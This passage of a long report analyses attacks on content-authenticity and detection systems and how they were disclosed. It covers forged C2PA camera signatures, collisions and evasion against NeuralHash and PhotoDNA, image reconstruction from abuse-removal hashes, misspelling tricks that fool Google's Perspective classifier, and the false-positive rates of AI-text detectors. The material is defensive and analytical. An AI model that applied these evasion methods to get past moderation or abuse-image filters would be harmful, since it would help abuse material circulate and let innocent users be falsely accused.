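Using these traces on a platform would be difficult. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, of which 1,000 have had a watermark removed. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 990 pictures correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly, so only about one flag in 11 would be right. A journalist examining a single suspicious photograph is in a better position, because they have other reasons to doubt it and time to look into them.

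A trace also shows only that somebody ran a removal tool, because the attacks leave traces even on pictures that never had a watermark. If operators treated traces as proof of AI origin, a dishonest person could run a removal tool on a genuine photograph and use the trace to claim that it was fake.

The trace classifiers learn from examples of a removal tool's output, which affects what should be released. Goonatilake and Ateniese do not claim that the classifiers would recognise output from a tool they were not trained on. An operator therefore needs a copy of each new removal tool, or a large set of pictures that have been through it. Releasing the code meets this need, but giving the operator a private copy meets it just as well. With a private copy, Google could have begun training on MarkNull's output before anyone else had the tool.

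## Attacks on signed provenance records and how they were disclosed

Anyone can strip signed metadata from a picture, so researchers who attack C2PA have mostly worked on forgery. The best-known forgeries put a valid signature on a false statement without breaking any cryptography.

### The chain of trust

C2PA connects a signing key to a known signer through certificates, the technology that also secures websites and signed PDF documents, according to C2PA (2025). For a photograph, the chain works like this:

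1. A certificate authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular signer. For Nikon's cameras, an outside vendor issues the certificate and the photographer loads it from Nikon's cloud service.
2. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera writes the metadata and signs it with its private key. A separate time-stamping authority can add a signed record of when this happened.
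3. A validator, the program that reads the metadata for a viewer, checks that the signature matches both the file and the certificate.
4. The validator checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.
5. The validator may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, meaning that it no longer vouches for the key. C2PA makes this check optional.

In the standard's early days, somebody put the camera maker Leica's name in a home-made certificate, and Adobe's public checking site displayed Leica's logo beside a picture signed with it. The site had apparently checked the name but not the key.

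Even if all five steps work, they don't establish where the picture came from. A signing program on an ordinary phone can confirm that it received certain pixels, but not that they came through the lens. *Signing Right Away*, a 2025 paper on hardware signing, calls the result "garbage in, gospel out". C2PA's own list of threats includes this problem, stolen keys, and data injected between a camera's lens and its processor. It also includes photographing a television screen, where the camera records everything correctly but the viewer draws the wrong conclusion.

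heise online's *Photo news* argues that the television trick is harmless, because a stranger's signed photograph of a president carries little weight, while one from a well-known agency photographer does. That is reasonable if the viewer knows who the photographer is. But since version 2.0, C2PA's trust model has vouched for the device or program that signs, and information about the person is an optional extra. A valid signature from a camera may therefore tell the viewer nothing about the person holding it.

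### Canon and Nikon, 2010 and 2011

Canon and Nikon sold image-authentication systems to customers such as police forces and news agencies long before C2PA existed. Both systems failed because attackers could extract the secret key from the camera. On 30 November 2010, Dmitry Sklyarov of ElcomSoft, a Russian company that makes password-recovery and forensic software, told a conference in Prague that he had done this with Canon's cameras. Canon used the same secret key to create and check authentication records. In one version of the system, all cameras of the same model shared a key, so extracting it from one camera was enough to forge pictures from any of them. ElcomSoft published joke forgeries that passed Canon's check, including an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the Moon.

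In April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from Nikon's cameras too. It said it had notified Nikon and CERT/CC, and that Nikon had shown no interest. It is less clear how much warning Canon had. Sklyarov thought Canon could do nothing for the cameras it had already sold. If he was right, an embargo would have done little except give Canon time to warn its customers.

C2PA's design avoids the worst of this because it uses different keys for signing and checking, and an authority can revoke one camera's certificate without affecting the others. Canon (2026) began introducing a C2PA system for news organisations in May 2026, after tests with Reuters. The system adds trusted timestamps because the capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong.

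### The Nikon Z6III, 2025

Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. The update let a Nikon camera sign photographs under C2PA for the first time. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* described the feature as technically in beta but available to the public.

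On 3 September, Adam Horshack, a photographer who had been studying the feature, reported on a public forum that the camera would sign photographs it hadn't taken. One of its ordinary functions, which combines pictures, accepted an image from elsewhere, and the camera signed the resulting file. The photography site DPReview put the story on its front page the same day.

Nikon does not appear to have received private notice of the flaw before it was made public. In a thread on another forum, *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025), Horshack wrote that he had found the flaw that day and linked to his public report. When another user wondered whether Nikon knew, Horshack replied that two news sites had asked the company for comment.

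Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service on 5 September. A week later Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and a public validator accepted it. He also said he would release the software he had written to prepare the picture. The software had other uses in photography. On 19 September Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance", according to the text in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

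One gap in these measures was that a camera that already held a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which deleted the certificate. A forger could keep signing by staying offline.

The other gap was outside Nikon's control. Horshack found that the available tools didn't check for revocation by default, and that his forgeries failed when he made a validator check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. He asked the maintainers of one widely used tool to change the default. Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, but other sites kept accepting the forged pictures.

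Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested the pug picture on two validators that C2PA's certification programme lists as conforming. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the signing certificate had been revoked. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's forced checks were already failing in September, so it probably happened earlier.

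The signing service had not returned a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon issued another firmware update for the Z6III in October 2026, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) doesn't mention C2PA. The delay is surprising because the obvious repair is to stop the camera from signing combined pictures. Nikon may have found a wider problem. Horshack doubted that the camera kept its private key in the dedicated hardware that C2PA recommends.

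### Whether a private report would have helped

Publishing at once did little visible harm here. The service was a week old and few people relied on it. Nikon issued the certificates itself, so it could stop within two days, much as VeriSign stopped signing with MD5. heise online judged that few faked photographs had probably resulted. An embargo would also have done harm, because photographers would have gone on signing pictures that Nikon later had to disown.

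A few weeks' notice would still have let validator maintainers switch on revocation checks, the slowest repair to arrive, before the method was public. Even if Horshack had warned Nikon, the warning might not have reached these maintainers, whose software determines what viewers see.

More testing before release might have avoided the question of disclosure. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* blamed Nikon for not giving new features to a reliable group of outside testers. heise online proposed that competing camera makers check each other's firmware, even if that delayed a launch. Horshack found the flaw within a week of the release, so a short trial with a few people like him would probably have caught it.

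In August 2026, Buchanan showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines, could be made to sign an AI-generated image. He published at least 90 days after reporting the problem privately to the companies concerned. He argues that nobody can realistically patch the underlying weakness in phones already sold, which would make a longer embargo of little use to their owners.

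### Krawetz and the coalition

Neal Krawetz, who runs the image-forensics company Hacker Factor, is a persistent critic of C2PA. At a 2024 conference on photo metadata, he presented the standard from an attacker's point of view and listed frauds that rely on pictures, including insurance, banking and shipping fraud and fake sick notes. According to Goedecke, Krawetz has also argued that someone with a camera development kit can easily trick a camera into signing a picture it didn't take. The Z6III was even easier to fool, because Horshack needed only a function in the camera's menu.

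Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, spoke at the same conference. In *Introduction to Content Credentials*, he said that "instead of guessing what is fake, we can provide information about the truth." An honest newspaper, for example, can use C2PA to show that a picture is its own, whatever forgers do. Krawetz is instead concerned with what happens when a dishonest person uses the same tools and viewers believe the result.

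His 2026 paper with researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the NSA is more technical. It makes four main complaints about C2PA's specification:

- **Revocation.** Validators don't have to check it, so they can accept signatures from keys that everyone knows to be compromised.
- **Timestamps.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace it undetected.
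- **Unprotected regions.** The signature may leave out parts of the file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the location there, and the researchers changed it without a validator noticing.
- **Certification.** The programme that approves products relies largely on what companies report about themselves, without examining their code.

Some of these weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. The optional revocation check queries the authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal whose pictures somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues note that a validator could reveal much less by downloading the full list of revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids this. The unprotected regions let a photographer remove a location after taking the picture, and the researchers propose extra signatures that would allow this safely.

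C2PA concedes that its list of threats is unfinished and that the specification itself may contain mistakes. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, from Microsoft, one of the coalition's founders, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance unless its maker builds a secure area into the hardware. They also called for continued adversarial testing of the standard and for updating trusted-signer lists after incidents.

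Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, introduced security levels for signing certificates, so that a validator can tell a well-protected signer from a weak one. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro also adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Revocation checking was still optional. Security levels are a sensible response to the Nikon flaw, but they depend on accurate ratings, and Buchanan's forgery came from an app with the top rating.

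Golaszewski and colleagues overstate a little when they say that C2PA achieves none of its security goals, because an attacker can't alter the protected part of a signed photograph without breaking the signature. But the attacker can replace that signature with another signer's, and a viewer will notice only by checking who signed. Their narrower advice, not to rely on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence, fits the Nikon and Pixel cases well.

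### What revocation repairs, and whom it hurts

Signed metadata, which the EU's Code of Practice asks companies to use alongside watermarks, is easier to repair after a forgery than watermarks are. Once the certificate is revoked, every validator that checks for revocation will reject the forged file, including copies people have already saved, whereas the operator of a watermark would have to reach those copies. Revocation depends on validators making the check, but there are far fewer validators than pictures.

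Revoking a certificate affects the genuine pictures signed with it as well as the forged ones. Nikon could have revoked only Horshack's certificate, but other owners might have used the same trick, so it revoked every owner's certificate. A photographer who had signed a genuine news picture on 30 August lost her proof that it was authentic. She can't sign it again, because the camera signs a photograph only when it saves the file. She still has the original raw file and perhaps witnesses, but a stranger who checks the picture may see a failed signature, which looks worse than none. The World Privacy Forum warns that even missing credentials can make viewers trust a file less.

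Trusted timestamps can limit the damage from a stolen key. If a thief steals a key on 1 June, the certificate authority can revoke only the signatures made after that date, because the thief can't get an honest time-stamping authority to certify an earlier one. Timestamps don't help when the signer was faulty from the start. The Z6III could sign forged pictures from the day Nikon switched the service on, so there was no date before which its signatures could be trusted.

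The timestamp flaw makes dated revocation less dependable even for stolen keys. An attacker could replace the timestamp on a genuine photograph with one dated after the theft, and a validator would then reject the photograph.

Revocation also removes provenance from more pictures the longer a flaw goes unnoticed. Suppose a news agency has 100 photographers who each file 50 signed pictures a day. If a flaw like Nikon's comes to light after nine days, the agency loses the provenance of 45,000 pictures. After a year, it loses more than 1.8 million, including any that it has since supplied as evidence. An operator in that position has a strong reason to delay revoking, and until it revokes, the forgeries remain valid too.

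Authentic files can fail validation without any attack. C2PA says validators can check its records indefinitely, even after the certificate expires. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

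## Attacks on image matching for abuse material

Golaszewski and colleagues could look for flaws in C2PA by reading its public specification, but researchers couldn't do that with PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that many large platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's design, and the organisations that supply the lists of known images don't publish those either. Publishing either could help people put the images back into circulation, but secrecy also left claims about PhotoDNA's accuracy largely untested for years.

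### How matching works and whom its failures hurt

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and similar bodies, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), share codes (hashes) for known abuse images with platforms. When an upload matches, the platform reviews and removes the picture under its own policy, and US platforms must report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. Ofcom has extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

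If someone alters a listed image until its code is no longer close to the one on the list, the platform lets it through. Strangers then go on sharing the abuse, which hurts the child in the picture, who may be an adult by now.

An innocent image can match a code on the list of known abuse material, by accident or because somebody forged the match. Its owner may lose an account or face a police inquiry. A flood of forgeries would also slow down the reviewers who look for real cases.

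A code can also leak information about the picture it came from. This hurts the people in the picture, including victims who submitted the code themselves to get the picture blocked. Leaks are a separate problem from removal and forgery attacks, and the operator may never notice one because matching still works normally.

### Apple's NeuralHash, 2021 to 2022

In early August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check photographs for known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies generally ran such checks on their own servers. Apple's hash, NeuralHash, used a neural network to summarise a picture's features and converted the summary into a 96-bit code. The device would compare this code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images. Apple would be able to decrypt and review an account's matching pictures only after about 30 matches.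 Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The first objections were about surveillance. EFF, the digital-rights group that had represented Felten's team in the SDMI case, warned that the scanning would open a back door and help authoritarian governments. Other critics pointed out that even if NeuralHash never made a mistake, whoever controlled the list could add pictures unrelated to child abuse.

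On 18 August the GitHub user AsuharietYgvar published what they said was a working copy of NeuralHash. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, noted that it was already in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system version that Apple had released months before announcing the plan. Within hours someone else had made two different images to which NeuralHash gave the same code, according to news reports that Tsai (2021) collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*.

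Apple replied that the extracted code was a generic version, not the one it would use for scanning. It also said that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret and had designed the system to account for collisions, as reported in Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. 9to5Mac added that a forger would need the list of abuse-image codes, which developers did not have. Apple also planned to recheck matches on its servers with a second hash that it would not publish.

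The next day, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two pairs of different, unaltered images with identical codes in ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs.

Apple postponed the launch on 3 September. In November, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt published the first comprehensive tests of NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2021). They used 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list and tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each had the same code as one of the dogs. They succeeded with 90.8%, although some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour. In a separate test, they changed the code of every picture, mostly with alterations people could hardly see. Some ordinary edits in a standard image editor also changed many bits of the code.

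Struppek and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a picture's subject from its code alone. It chose correctly among 1,000 subjects 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. One code therefore reveals little, but many codes from the same person could reveal more.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. It said in a statement, which Gizmodo reproduced, that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". The following year Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave more reasons in a letter to a child-safety group. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), he wrote that scanning could give data thieves new openings, lead to bulk surveillance and create demand for searching encrypted messages.

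### What the collisions changed

Apple did not cite NeuralHash's collisions as a reason for abandoning its plan to scan photos for abuse material. CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) attributed the decision to the privacy backlash. Apple defended the design when the collisions appeared and has kept NeuralHash on its devices ever since.

The collisions probably hurt Apple's credibility, since it was asking people to believe a one-in-a-trillion error rate. Apple postponed the launch 16 days after the extraction, but by then privacy groups had been campaigning for about a month, so the order of events can't show how much each contributed to the delay. If the collisions had been the only problem, Apple could have improved the hash before launch, since nobody relied on it yet. But even a perfect hash would not have answered the objections that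 Apple later gave as its reasons.

Publishing the extracted model also did little harm, because Apple had not yet started running the check, so there was nothing for an abuse image to evade. As with HAWK, outsiders found the weakness while the operator could still abandon the system, although Apple had not invited them to look.

### Attacks on PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA has been in use since 2009, when Microsoft developed it with the computer scientist Hany Farid. More than 150 organisations used it by 2023, according to the European Commission. A copy of the program leaked in 2021, and researchers can also get it from publicly available forensic software. With either copy, researchers could compute codes for their own pictures without knowing how the program worked.

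In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues used such a copy to make removal and forgery attacks on PhotoDNA, and made the same kinds of attack on PDQ, an open-source hash from Facebook. In their forgery test on 30 pairs of photographs, 17 attempts against PhotoDNA and all 30 against PDQ came as close to a match as the researchers had aimed for. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), however, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust, though such tests can't rule out better attacks than the ones the testers chose.

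*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Using this description, both kinds of attack succeeded close to 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. Earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines and had produced only near matches.

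The researchers reported the attacks to Microsoft through coordinated disclosure. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version now in use, and specific details were withheld for safety reasons. Muffett notes in *PseudoDNA* that the team also set up a public website about the flaws.

Other researchers are making attacks on perceptual hashes more general. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents one method for causing either misses or false alarms. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for forgery programs automatically. If such searches work well, attackers will need less expertise, and keeping a hash's design secret will protect it less.

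### Errors on photographs that nobody altered

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) tested how often NeuralHash and PhotoDNA fail without an attacker. They ran both on 202,599 celebrity portraits, which included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. Microsoft doesn't say how close two PhotoDNA codes must be to count as a match, so they tried a strict and a looser setting from earlier studies. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical codes.

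| | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA, strict | PhotoDNA, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches between different portraits | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates missed | About two thirds | 24% | 18% |
| Estimated chance that a portrait falsely matches something in a set of a million | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.16% |

These figures differ sharply from the official ones. A European Commission report in 2023 put PhotoDNA's rate of false positives at no more than one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how he got it. The same number appears in the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, so it may have been a design target that was later reported as a test result.

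The researchers say that the real rate is many orders of magnitude worse, but part of that gap comes from what they counted. The portraits form about 20 billion pairs, and the strict setting produced one false match. That result is compatible with the official figure if the figure describes a comparison between two pictures. But a platform compares each upload with a whole list, and the 2008 requirement was about misclassifying an image, not a pair. At the estimated rates, a platform that checked 100 million innocent portraits against a million similar ones would wrongly flag about 5,000 at the strict setting and 160,000 at the looser one.

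The tools probably make fewer errors on real platforms than in this test. Most of the portraits show a single face from the front, so they look unusually alike, and the researchers found no false matches in a collection of photographs without people. Their count of missed duplicates also includes different photographs of the same person in nearly the same pose, which a tool for finding copies arguably doesn't need to match.

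Apple's 30-match threshold would have prevented most mistakes of this kind. At a false-match rate of 0.06% per picture, someone with 10,000 portraits could expect six false matches, and someone with 50,000 could expect 30. The second hash on Apple's servers might have caught the remaining errors, but outsiders couldn't test it.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) posted an early version of their study in November 2024 and notified Apple and Microsoft. Apple reproduced all the results, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking for solutions. Microsoft began discussions with the researchers, who confirmed that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use. An updated NeuralHash, which appeared on Macs in early 2024 without explanation, performed about as badly as the original. Apple hasn't said what it now uses NeuralHash for.

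### Recovering pictures from their codes

Take It Down is a free NCMEC service for people who fear that someone will spread a nude or sexual picture taken of them before they were 18. The website computes a PDQ code on the person's device and sends only the code to NCMEC, which shares it with participating platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and OnlyFans. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023. NCMEC assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from its code.

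In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a picture can be reconstructed from its perceptual hash, the code used to match it. They trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their codes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015. They then gave it codes for portraits it had not seen, produced by PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simpler hash. In the examples they show, the generated pictures often reproduced the person's hair colour, hair length and face shape, but not an exact likeness.

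Hawkes and colleagues' numerical scores are less striking. They computed codes for each original and its reconstruction, and counted how many bits agreed. For pictures rebuilt from PDQ codes, the average agreement was 54.8% measured with PDQ and 65.6% with the simpler hash. Two unrelated pictures also agree on about half their bits, although the researchers describe a score of 50% as recovering half of an image's features. The generator had also learned what a celebrity portrait looks like, so it could fill in a plausible face. The researchers did not test whether a stranger could identify the person from the reconstruction.

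PhotoDNA codes still leak some information about the original picture. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from them using a different method. But Hawkes and colleagues' advice to protect a code almost as carefully as the picture itself goes somewhat further than their evidence supports.

The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 to say that their results contradicted its assurance, and offered details of a safer design. They had received no reply by the time they published, and the website had not changed. They kept their code and trained models private, offering to share them only with other researchers and organisations such as NCMEC after checking each request. This was sensible because the people at risk could do nothing about codes they had already submitted.

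NCMEC could have corrected the sentence on its website almost immediately, but repairing the system is harder. Hawkes and colleagues propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would show a platform only the reported codes that match pictures it already holds. They knew of no existing version that suited the service and planned to develop one.

Until then, they advise people to report a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect that someone will post it. This exception covers a teenager whom a blackmailer is threatening to expose, but someone who reads only that the tool is unsafe might miss it. The blackmailer already has the picture, so its code gives them nothing new. For that teenager, the chance of blocking the picture probably outweighs the risk that someone at a platform, or a thief who breaks into one, will reconstruct a blurry likeness.

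### Why secrecy is hard to give up

PhotoDNA can't follow Kerckhoffs's principle because it has no secret key. Organisations that share a list must all compute the same code from the same picture, so anyone who learns the method can compute it too. If each platform had its own key, each would need its own list, computed from the original images.

Keeping the matching method secret gives some protection, but the method has leaked, and researchers have now described it. Keeping the lists secret still makes forgery harder, though Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker who had illegally obtained listed images could compute their codes. It also prevents the public from checking what is on the lists. Apple had the same conflict with its NeuralHash algorithm. The security blog Educated Guesswork observed that hiding the algorithm was the main defence Apple could have used against altered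 images, but that this would have undermined its promise that outsiders could verify the system.

Researchers can't lawfully collect abuse images to test on. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such images for help and had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper. Those organisations could run an outside team's test themselves and publish only the error rates. This would show whether the results on portraits carry over to abuse images, without releasing any images, codes or attacks.

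Meta reported that 0.12% of its detections in 2024 were found to be false positives after appeals, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. This figure leaves out false positives that users didn't appeal, and it doesn't measure how many abuse images the system missed.

Warning the children in the pictures about a removal attack on PhotoDNA wouldn't help them, because they can't switch to another tool. In this respect, PhotoDNA is more like Carlini's enrolment system than Glaze, where artists could at least stop posting. Microsoft and the platforms can act on a private report. Legislators deciding whether to require scanning need to know that the attack works, how often it succeeds and what resources it takes, but they don't need the program. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel released no new code or trained models and will consider requests from legitimate researchers. The description in the March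 paper is harder to defend on these grounds. Cryptographers need it to check the result, but it may also help attackers who can use the mathematics but couldn't have worked it out themselves.

An embargo would have to be long to allow a full repair. Replacing the hash means recomputing every list, and Young and colleagues warn that moving an existing database to a new hash may not be possible. They suggest longer codes as one defence, but longer codes also reveal more about the picture. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen neural-network hashes without retraining them, but this wouldn't repair PhotoDNA, which doesn't use a neural network.

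The research is already part of a political dispute in the European Union. The EU exemption that allowed voluntary scanning lapsed in spring 2026, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue scanning, according to The Guardian's *‘Irresponsible failure’*. Parliament approved a new temporary exemption in July, and negotiators are now discussing a permanent one. By 1 December, 594 scientists had cited the PhotoDNA work in *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026) as a reason to reject indiscriminate scanning. They say attackers could falsely accuse hundreds of thousands of users. Forgeries on that scale are technically plausible, but the letter gives no example of anyone making them outside a laboratory.

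Dan Sexton, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief technology officer, defends the technology in *Separating fact from fiction* (2026). He argues that no single check is perfect, but that several together, including human review, can cover one another's gaps. He also calls for strong redress for people who are wrongly flagged. Human review is a reasonable answer to accidental matches, since a reviewer can see that a holiday photograph is innocent, but it doesn't help with altered images that the hash misses, because reviewers never see them. Sexton's article appeared three months after the March paper. It says that PhotoDNA can recognise images modified to evade detection, and doesn't mention the new attacks.

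The Canadian Centre for Child Protection complains that academics ask for an "acceptable number" of errors without naming one. It points out that speed cameras and airport scanners also make mistakes, and that people usually respond by adopting procedures to handle the errors. Its complaint is fair, but the makers of speed cameras can test them on real cars and publish the results. Outsiders don't know what setting each platform uses for PhotoDNA or how often PhotoDNA fails on real abuse images.

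## Attacks on content classifiers and AI-text detectors

A classifier has to judge content that nobody has checked before, whereas PhotoDNA only has to recognise copies of pictures on a list. The classifier therefore makes mistakes every day even if nobody attacks it, which makes it hard to tell a newly discovered flaw from an ordinary error.

### Why one wrong answer is not a bug

A flaw in ordinary software usually comes from particular lines of code, which a programmer can correct. A classifier learns to recognize abusive comments from examples, so no line of code defines them. Abusive and harmless comments share many features, so the classifier will misjudge some wherever the operator sets the threshold, and anyone who tries enough sentences will find one. A researcher has found more than that if she measures an error rate well above what the operator admits, or discovers a method that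 reliably changes the result.

The operator can add the failures to the training examples and retrain the model. This usually corrects those examples, but it also shifts the scores of other content, which causes new errors. The description of the attack stays public, so an attacker can try it on each new version with a single query and, if it fails, try a variation.

A classifier produces a false positive when it flags harmless or human-made content, and a false negative when it misses abusive or AI-made content. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but generally increases false negatives. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, for instance 0.5%, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches at that rate.

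Even a low false-positive rate can lead to many false accusations. If a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, it could wrongly flag up to about 100 essays.

| AI-written essays among the 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
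| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* on AI detection uses the same two rates to warn that the probability that a flag is correct can range from less than 50% to near certainty. The university doesn't know which row applies to it because it doesn't know how many students used AI. In every row, at least 80 honest students face an accusation. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that a detector at Washington State University checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and that the university estimated almost 1,500 of the flags were wrong.

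The risk of a false flag also grows over the course of a degree. If errors were random, a student who submitted 40 essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag. In practice errors probably cluster, because the features of a student's style that triggered the first flag are still there in the next essay. Fewer students would then be falsely accused, but those students would be accused repeatedly.

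### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely its rudeness is to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people. Jigsaw opened a public demonstration page on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington. The next day, researchers at that university used the page to get abusive sentences past the model.

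In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) made small changes to the spelling and punctuation of nine sample sentences from the tool's web page. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, although readers would still have understood the insults. The opposite error was just as easy to produce. When the researchers negated the sentences, so that most no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

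Nine hand-altered sentences can't establish a success rate, but a change that worked on a word in one sentence tended to work in others, so an attacker could reuse it. Hosseini and colleagues proposed three defences. Training on altered words can't cover every variant, and a spelling checker may cause more false alarms. Temporarily blocking users whose comments are repeatedly flagged makes it harder to keep trying variations.

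The paper mentions no private notice to Google, but Jigsaw welcomed the research. Jigsaw's product manager, CJ Adams, said "It's great to see research like this" and invited researchers to work with Jigsaw on finding weaknesses, the BBC reported in *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*. Publishing at once probably did little harm, because the New York Times was still only planning to use Perspective, as a first check before human moderators, and people had been misspelling insults to get past word filters for years.

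Other failures that year involved no attacker. Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported that Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Quartz listed "some races are inferior to others" at 18%. Words for minority groups had appeared mostly in abusive comments in the training data, so the model had learned to treat those words as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would improve.

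Perspective did improve on bias, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) credits the criticism with changing it "in leaps and bounds". Progress against evasion was slower. The Next Web's *Google’s AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with ‘love’* (2018) reported that typos, extra spaces and added harmless words could still fool the software. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a paper on the negation problem, found no significant improvement since the 2017 attack. It also cites Google's advice against using the software for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Bias may have been easier to reduce because developers can add harmless comments containing the few dozen affected words to the training data, whereas they can't list every way to misspell an insult.

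Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool, and offers users no direct help in moving to another service. Researchers who used Perspective to measure abuse in language models' output will also lose it. Anyone can use the 2017 method to test whether its replacements have the same weakness.

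### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI offered a free classifier to help teachers and others recognise AI-written text. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. If 100 essays in a batch of 1,000 were AI-written, it would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 human-written ones, so about three flags in four would be wrong.

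OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector in July 2023 because of "its low rate of accuracy", according to a note quoted in Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. Even without an attack, the error rates OpenAI had already published gave teachers good reason not to rely on it. OpenAI said it would look into better ways to establish where text comes from, a category that includes watermarks.

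### Bias against non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, April 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

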